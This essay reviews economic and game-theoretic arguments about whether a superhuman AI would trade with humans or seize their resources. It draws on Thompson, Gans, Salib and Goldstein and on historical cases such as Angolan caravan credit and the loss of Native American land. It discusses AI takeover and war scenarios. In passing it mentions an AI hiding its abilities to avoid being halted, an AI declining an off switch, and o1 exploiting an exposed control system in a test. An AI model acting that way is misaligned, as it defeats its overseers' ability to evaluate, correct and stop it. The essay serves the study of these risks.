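The game leaves out some things a very strong AI might do. The AI could take the zinc and take back its payment, unless people had already eaten or used up the payment. It could also force people to work. People can't protect land or ore by withholding work, because both already exist.

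Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing people have. It would have little reason to steal, but its activities might harm people as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to do so. But they would need to find something it would accept, which is difficult if it wants nothing from them.

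### One AI or many

In Thompson's games, how people are treated depends more on whether several AIs can rob the same people than on how many AIs there are. If five AIs can all reach one town, any zinc that one leaves behind goes to the other four, so none gains by taking less. A single ruler keeps the benefit of its own restraint. Several AIs that each hold a secure area compete for people, so they may take even less than a single ruler would, unless they agree not to compete.

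Rivals can also make an AI less patient. In the original example, with no machines to replace people, an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 taxes people rather than plundering them. But if it has a one-in-four chance each period of losing its area to a rival, it values the next period at only 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, of the present one. That is just below the 0.74 needed for taxing to be the better choice, so it plunders. Competition protects people best when rivals can attract them but can't conquer the place where they live.

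AIs that care about people may still leave the giving to one another, because when one provides for people, the others that care are satisfied too and can keep their own resources. Mohseni shows that if AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, people's share falls to at most the amount needed to restore their pre-AI standard of living, unless every AI with resources cares enough. A single dominant AI can't leave the giving to others, but people then depend entirely on that AI.

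### An AI that fears what it would build

In *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (Digitopoly, 2017), the economist Joshua Gans gave a different argument for restraint, in which the AI never becomes strong enough to rob people. He called it preliminary at the time.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts from an economic model of a jungle, where anyone can take everything owned by anyone weaker. A paperclip-making AI stronger than every human takes everything, provided more resources always mean more paperclips. But a new AI would first have to acquire that strength. It could rob the weakest person, use the proceeds to become stronger and move on to the next. It would continue as long as overpowering each victim took fewer resources than the victim owned.

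Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that it can gain power only through an AI that specialises in power. The paperclip AI now has the same problem as its human makers, because an AI built to gain power would be stronger than it and would take its resources too. Ordering the power-seeking AI to hand over what it seized wouldn't help, since that AI could never be sure that it had enough power or that its work was finished. The paperclip AI therefore never switches one on. It does build research AIs, which gain no power of their own, and it gets its resources by trading. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI's existence can't make people worse off, although an AI that only trades could still outbid tenants for land.

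The proof is valid, but its assumptions are strong. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself and keep its goals, and that he can't settle whether it could. Thompson deliberately took the harder case of an AI strong enough to control any others it uses. The proof also assumes that the paperclip AI would certainly lose control of a power-seeker. Suppose the paperclip AI can safely make 1,000 paperclips, but could make a billion with a loyal power-seeker's help. If it values paperclips in proportion to their number, it should take the risk whenever the chance of loyalty is better than one in a million.

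Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, tried to reach a similar conclusion without Gans's assumptions. An AI might try to make its successor safe by copying its own goal into it. But if that goal counts only the paperclips made by the AI that holds it, the two become competitors. Salib argues that the outcome depends on the order in which AIs become able to improve themselves, recognise the danger of doing so and align an improved AI. He expects an AI of about human ability to recognise the danger before it can prevent it, and predicts that progress would then level off for a time if the AIs could decide.

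AIs that would prefer not to be improved may be unable to prevent it. Salib acknowledges that people might build superhuman AIs without help from AIs, and competing developers have reasons to continue whatever their current models would prefer. His argument is a good reason to doubt that every capable AI would rush to improve itself, but it offers little protection if people make the improvements.

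### Wars that both sides would rather avoid

All of these arguments assume that each side understands its situation. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers what happens when it doesn't, or when neither side can trust the other's promises. He uses a standard model from political science in which two sides divide a pot of resources or fight over it. If the AI would win with probability *p*, and war would destroy a fraction *d* of the pot, fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humans. Both prefer peace if the AI's share *x* satisfies

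*p*(1 − *d*) ≤ *x* ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

If an AI and humans were equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources in dispute, any deal that gave the AI between 40% and 60% of them would be better for both sides than fighting. The range is as wide as the fraction that war would destroy, so as long as war destroys something, there is some deal that both sides prefer.

But the two sides have to agree roughly on who would win. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the pot, the AI puts its own chance of winning at 70%, and humans put theirs at 60%. The AI then wants at least 56% of the pot and humans want at least 48%, which adds up to 104%. When war would destroy a fifth of the pot, no deal is possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

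Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree about their chances in a war. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show who would win. There have been no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and the weapons might be new. Biological weapons may not harm an AI. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently, and people used to obedient machines may overestimate their own chances. An AI that hides its abilities so that developers won't halt it would make war more likely, because people who underestimate it will offer it too little.

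The commitment problem that makes people halt AI development in Mohseni's model can also cause a war. Suppose there are two rounds, each with a pot of 1, and a war in the first round decides who gets both pots and destroys a fifth of each. Humans have a 70% chance of winning now, so fighting now is worth 1.12 to them. If they wait, their chance falls to 10%, and the AI can then give them as little as 0.08. They would need 1.04 in the first round to make waiting worthwhile, but the pot is only 1. Both sides would be better off if humans got 1.3 over the two rounds and the AI got 0.7, but humans attack because the AI can't credibly promise to give them their share of the second pot.

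Goldstein expects shifts in power to be large and sudden, because more data and computing power make AIs more capable, some abilities appear abruptly, and AIs may help improve themselves. Some of the things people and AIs would most want to bargain over would also change their relative power. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would people who allowed an AI to improve itself.

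A war between humans and AIs may be hard to limit once it has begun. Human enemies often stop at a river or a border, or avoid using poison gas, because each expects the other to do the same. Such limits work best when both sides have similar things to protect. AIs may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be inside human cities. The clear difference between humans and machines could help machines agree to rob only humans, but it would also make it harder for the two sides to agree on rules of war.

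Goldstein proposes lowering the risk by measuring AI abilities better and capping how fast they grow. He also suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect, and giving them rights to trade, as he and Salib proposed. Building AIs with many different designs might also reduce the danger of war by making it harder for them to act together against people, though it would not help if the AIs were competing to rob the same people.

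Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human power. As one side becomes far stronger, it loses less and less by going to war, and eventually it has no reason to bargain. He notes that people who step on an anthill are not in a strategic conflict with the ants.

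## What history and present AI systems show

Thompson borrowed two of his games from economists who used them to explain how real traders and rulers behaved. In those cases, no court could punish the stronger side, and it had little reason to be kind. The trade argument assumes the same about a superhuman machine.

### Traders who could have robbed their suppliers

The game in which an AI pays people before they produce anything is based on trade in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) reconstructs this trade from the reports of about 20 European travellers. Caravans went inland from the Angolan coast to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber from villages. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people, many of them slaves who carried the goods. Villagers could get guns only from these traders, so a caravan could usually overpower a village and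 leave with its loot, while the villagers stayed where they were. Villagers could refuse to trade with a caravan that had robbed them, but it could still come back and rob them again.

Robbery was common, but there was also a great deal of trade. By the end of the century, lawful exports from the remote interior through Angola were worth nearly $4 million a year. Leeson argues that this trade was possible because villagers left the ivory, wax and rubber in the forest until somebody had paid for them. The traveller Paul Pogge described traders who paid elephant hunters and rubber gatherers in advance, then waited months or years for delivery. Villagers mostly asked for things they would soon use up, such as alcohol and tobacco, so the traders could not take the payment back. A trader who was owed rubber also had a reason to protect the village from other caravans. If the goods never came,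 he took what he could find. One trader seized ten men and ten goats from a chief who had failed to pay.

Leeson's best evidence is the timing of credit's spread. Travellers rarely mentioned credit in the first half of the nineteenth century, when slaves were a more important export. It became common after the abolition of the Angolan slave trade in 1836 and of slavery in 1858, as ivory, rubber and wax grew more important. This fits his explanation, because villagers can leave rubber in the trees but cannot hide themselves from slave traders. But he has no count of how many caravans traded and how many plundered, and credit might have spread because gathering rubber takes a long time.

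Villages whose wealth consisted of slaves and livestock needed another defence. Their headmen demanded tribute before anyone could trade. Caravans that came to rob ignored the demand, but those that wanted to keep trading paid, so peaceful traders in effect compensated the village for what the robbers stole. Some headmen had a little power to enforce the demand, for example because the only canoe was on their side of the river.

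The caravans support the claim that a much stronger party can gain more by trading than by taking, even without law or sympathy. Trading brought more because the traders needed people to find and collect the goods. A machine with robots that could tap rubber trees would not need to pay anyone in advance. The evidence is mixed on whether the weaker side earns enough. Leeson expects that a caravan with no competitors would have paid villagers barely more than they could get without trade. Where there was plenty of trade, villagers could do much better. The explorer Verney Lovett Cameron complained that some already had so much cloth that they would sell him nothing, or asked more than he could afford.

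Thompson's taxing AI is based on Mancur Olson's account of bandits who settle down. Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) gives the example of Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord who ruled part of China in the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, but he also fought the roving bandits, and his subjects apparently preferred him to them. Unlike a roving band, he would lose tax revenue the next year if he ruined his subjects. The example illustrates a motive for restraint, but not how often rulers have acted on it. It also supports only part of the trade argument. Like the caravans, Feng depended on people to produce what he took, but his subjects could not refuse his taxes the way a seller can refuse a price.

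### Buying and seizing land in North America

Settlers in North America mainly wanted land, and most of them had no need for the people who lived on it. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, set out to explain why settlers and the US government sometimes bought this land and sometimes fought for it. They assumed that each side compares the costs and gains of fighting with those of negotiating. Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, put the condition for trade as

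cost of fighting − gain from fighting − cost of trading > 0

Suppose some land is worth 100 to settlers, a war for it would cost 120 and negotiating would cost 10. The war would cost 10 more than the land's value and the cost of negotiating combined, so the settlers negotiate. If other people fund an army that bears 80 of the war's cost, the settlers pay only 40. That is 70 less than the combined 110, so they prefer war, although the country as a whole spends 120 to gain 100.

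The record broadly fits this. In every decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with Native American nations than it fought battles with them, according to a summary by the journalist John Tierney quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. After the Civil War, the number of battles soared and the treaties stopped. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, another summary of the article, dates the end of the peaceful period to about 1830.

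In *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, published in The American Conservative, Shawn Regan, who researches property and the environment, describes the two main reasons Anderson and McChesney gave for the change. The first was that land claims were harder to enforce on the Plains, where people followed the bison. Eastern nations were mostly farmers with clear claims that their neighbours recognised, so a buyer knew whom to pay. The second reason was the army. Early settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, but a permanent army let them pass the cost to taxpayers. Anderson and McChesney also wrote that a permanent army "creates a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare", a passage quoted in the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*.

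Candela and Geloso found similar evidence among the Acadians, French settlers around the Bay of Fundy. The Acadians lived beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century with almost no violence, although much of the land was good for farming. Neither France nor Britain took much interest in governing or defending the Acadians, so anyone who started a fight would have had to bear the consequences. In Quebec, by contrast, France sent 1,200 soldiers in 1665 to a colony of 3,215 people. Both the Acadians and the Mi'kmaq also made decisions largely by consensus, which made it hard for a few who might gain from a war to drag in the rest. The peace ended for reasons unrelated to trade between the neighbours, when the British army and navy deported most of the Acadians in 1755.

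A machine might shift the losses from fighting onto others in the same way. If it could direct soldiers or weapons that somebody else had paid for, it might attack people even when the total losses exceeded the gains. This weakens the argument that a machine will avoid force because it is wasteful, which works only if whoever chooses force also bears the waste.

### What a purchase was worth

The early treaties between the United States and Native American nations are an excellent example of peace through self-interest, but the two sides were roughly equal in strength, so the treaties are weak evidence that the strong prefer to buy. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2022) describes a new government with little money, no standing army and a fear of invasion from Canada. Native American nations arguably had the military advantage, and could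 ally themselves with a European power. By 1790 the government had concluded that buying land would be cheaper than seizing it. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that a war would cost taxpayers a thousand times what the intruding settlers' farms were worth, and that he would rather send soldiers against the settlers.

Later purchases were peaceful in a much weaker sense. In *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, Kades (2000) accepts Anderson and McChesney's finding that the United States took few acres by direct force, but rejects their sharp division between raiding and trading. He describes a range of methods between the two, which the government combined to get land as cheaply as it could. Settlers spread disease and thinned out the game that Native Americans hunted, which weakened their resistance. In his view, Europeans would have been more brutal if brutality had been cheaper.

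The law helped keep land prices low. From 1790, nobody could buy land from a Native American nation except through a public treaty with the federal government. The Supreme Court confirmed the principle in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* in 1823. Kades argues that the rule's main effect was to stop buyers from bidding against each other. If a group of AIs adopted a similar rule among themselves, people would lose the benefit of AIs competing to buy their property, even though every sale would be legal.

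Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested how military strength affected treaty terms and concluded that the government used its superiority to pay less. Carlos and colleagues found a similar pattern in the timing of land transfers, using the number of settlers per square mile in 1,855 present-day counties at the start of each decade. Even thin settlement in a neighbouring county made a nation more likely to lose land during the decade, after allowing for settlers already in the county itself. The wording of treaties and other land agreements also grew harsher over the century, whereas having more buyers nearby should have improved the terms if owners were secure. Wording is only an indirect measure of what people received, but this trend agrees with Wood's result on prices.

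These are bargains of the kind that worry Mohseni, in which the weaker party agrees because refusing would be worse. Even after agreeing, the weaker party could not rely on the stronger one to keep its word. In 1851 more than 100 nations in California signed 18 treaties, giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify them because the land set aside included places where settlers might want to mine. The treaties stayed hidden, and the nations lost their land without payment. In 1871 Congress ended treaty-making with Native nations.

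The Cherokee did much of what a defender of trade might advise. They grew more than they needed and used the American courts. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. But gold had been found on part of it, and the state wanted the land. In 1835 a group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the territory. The Cherokee Nation rejected the treaty as invalid, but the army later marched the people who remained to what is now Oklahoma. Producing things of value did not save them, because settlers could use the same land.

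### How much land was lost

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much land tribes lost in total in the United States, excluding Alaska and Hawaii. It compares each tribe's earliest recorded lands with its present ones, using treaties, court records, government maps and Indigenous nations' own archives.

| Measure | Estimate |
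|---|---|
| Fall in total area, counting shared land once for each tribe | 98.9% |
| Fall in total area, counting shared land only once | 93.9% |
| Tribes with no recognised land today | 42.1% |
| Average present area of the others, compared with their historical area | 2.6% |
| Average distance of forced moves | 239 km |

The present lands are also less likely to lie over valuable oil and gas, and are more exposed to extreme heat. The figures are approximate. Farrell and colleagues mapped historical territory by whole counties, which can exaggerate the area a tribe used, but mapped present lands in much smaller units. Gaps in the records have the opposite effect, because they leave out land and some smaller tribes. Neither problem is likely to change the conclusion that almost all the land was lost.

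This history counts heavily against the third and fourth claims of the trade argument, that the weaker side's share will be enough to live on and that the arrangement will last. It also counts against one of Hanson's reasons for optimism, that a society cannot easily rob one group without endangering everyone else's property. Carlos and colleagues point out that settlers' property rights grew stronger while those of Indigenous nations grew weaker. Americans distinguished between the two groups, so settlers who owned property had little reason to feel threatened. The distinction between machines and humans would be at least as clear.

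One of the exceptions gives Hanson some support. When the government pressed Native American communities in Michigan to move west, only 651 of about 8,000 people went. By 1850 some 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with money saved from treaty payments. Holding land under the settlers' law seems to have helped them stay. It probably also helped that Michigan's land and climate attracted fewer settlers than Georgia's, so there was less to gain by removing them.

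The comparison with settlers could overstate or understate the danger from AI. Settlers needed farmland to feed a population that grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, while a machine might need only deserts or asteroids. But settlers also had consciences, churches and newspapers that sometimes objected to what was happening, and a machine that gives human welfare no weight would have no similar source of objection.

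### Horses and mules

Sceptics often cite horses because the animals' work lost its value without any war. US farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors, trucks and cars had taken over most of their work. The decline took four decades, longer than most horses live, so much of it could have happened because owners bred fewer replacements.

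Horses kept a comparative advantage in some tasks, but as Yudkowsky observed, their work no longer covered their upkeep. Their decline also shows that a long period of usefulness can end quickly. Horses had worked beside machines for most of the nineteenth century, when railways created more demand for hauling goods to and from stations.

People differ from horses in ways that could matter a great deal. A horse did not own the field it ploughed, so when a tractor raised the harvest, all of the gain went to humans. A horse with legal title to the field could have lived on the rent, and many people already own shares in the companies that build the machines. People can also learn a new trade, refuse an offer, form a union, vote and decide how many children to have. Horses could do none of this, and their owners controlled their breeding.

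Most of the advantages people have over horses protect them only while others respect their choices and property titles. Native Americans could negotiate, own land and go to court, and still lost nearly all of what they had. Horses owned no property, so their history is evidence about wages but almost no evidence about whether machines would leave property owners alone.

### Present AI systems

Evidence from present AI systems is much thinner. Thompson cites experiments in which even rudimentary systems pursued subgoals that would give them more power, or showed an interest in doing so. Mohseni cites others in which AI systems acted as if they had goals their developers did not intend. These results support the assumptions, shared by defenders of trade and sceptics, that a machine may have its own aims and will seek resources to pursue them.

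Tests of present AI systems hardly test the economic argument, which concerns how an AI would get the resources it wants. When OpenAI's o1 used an exposed control system to get the secret in a security test, it had no goods to trade, no property to lose and no business with the testers that a shortcut would spoil, whereas a caravan that robbed a village lost the rubber its people would have gathered for it the next year. O1's behaviour is therefore no evidence that an AI with something to lose would prefer theft to trade.

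An experiment could test the trade argument more directly by giving AI agents goods of their own and letting them keep or break contracts with weaker agents. Researchers could vary how much the stronger agents need the weaker ones' work, how likely they are to be punished, and whether other strong agents can see what they do. If incentives explain honest dealing, the stronger agents should steal more when they need the weaker ones less and are less likely to be punished. The trade argument does not predict that an agent would keep its contracts when it could safely steal, so if one did, researchers would have to look for the reason in its training.
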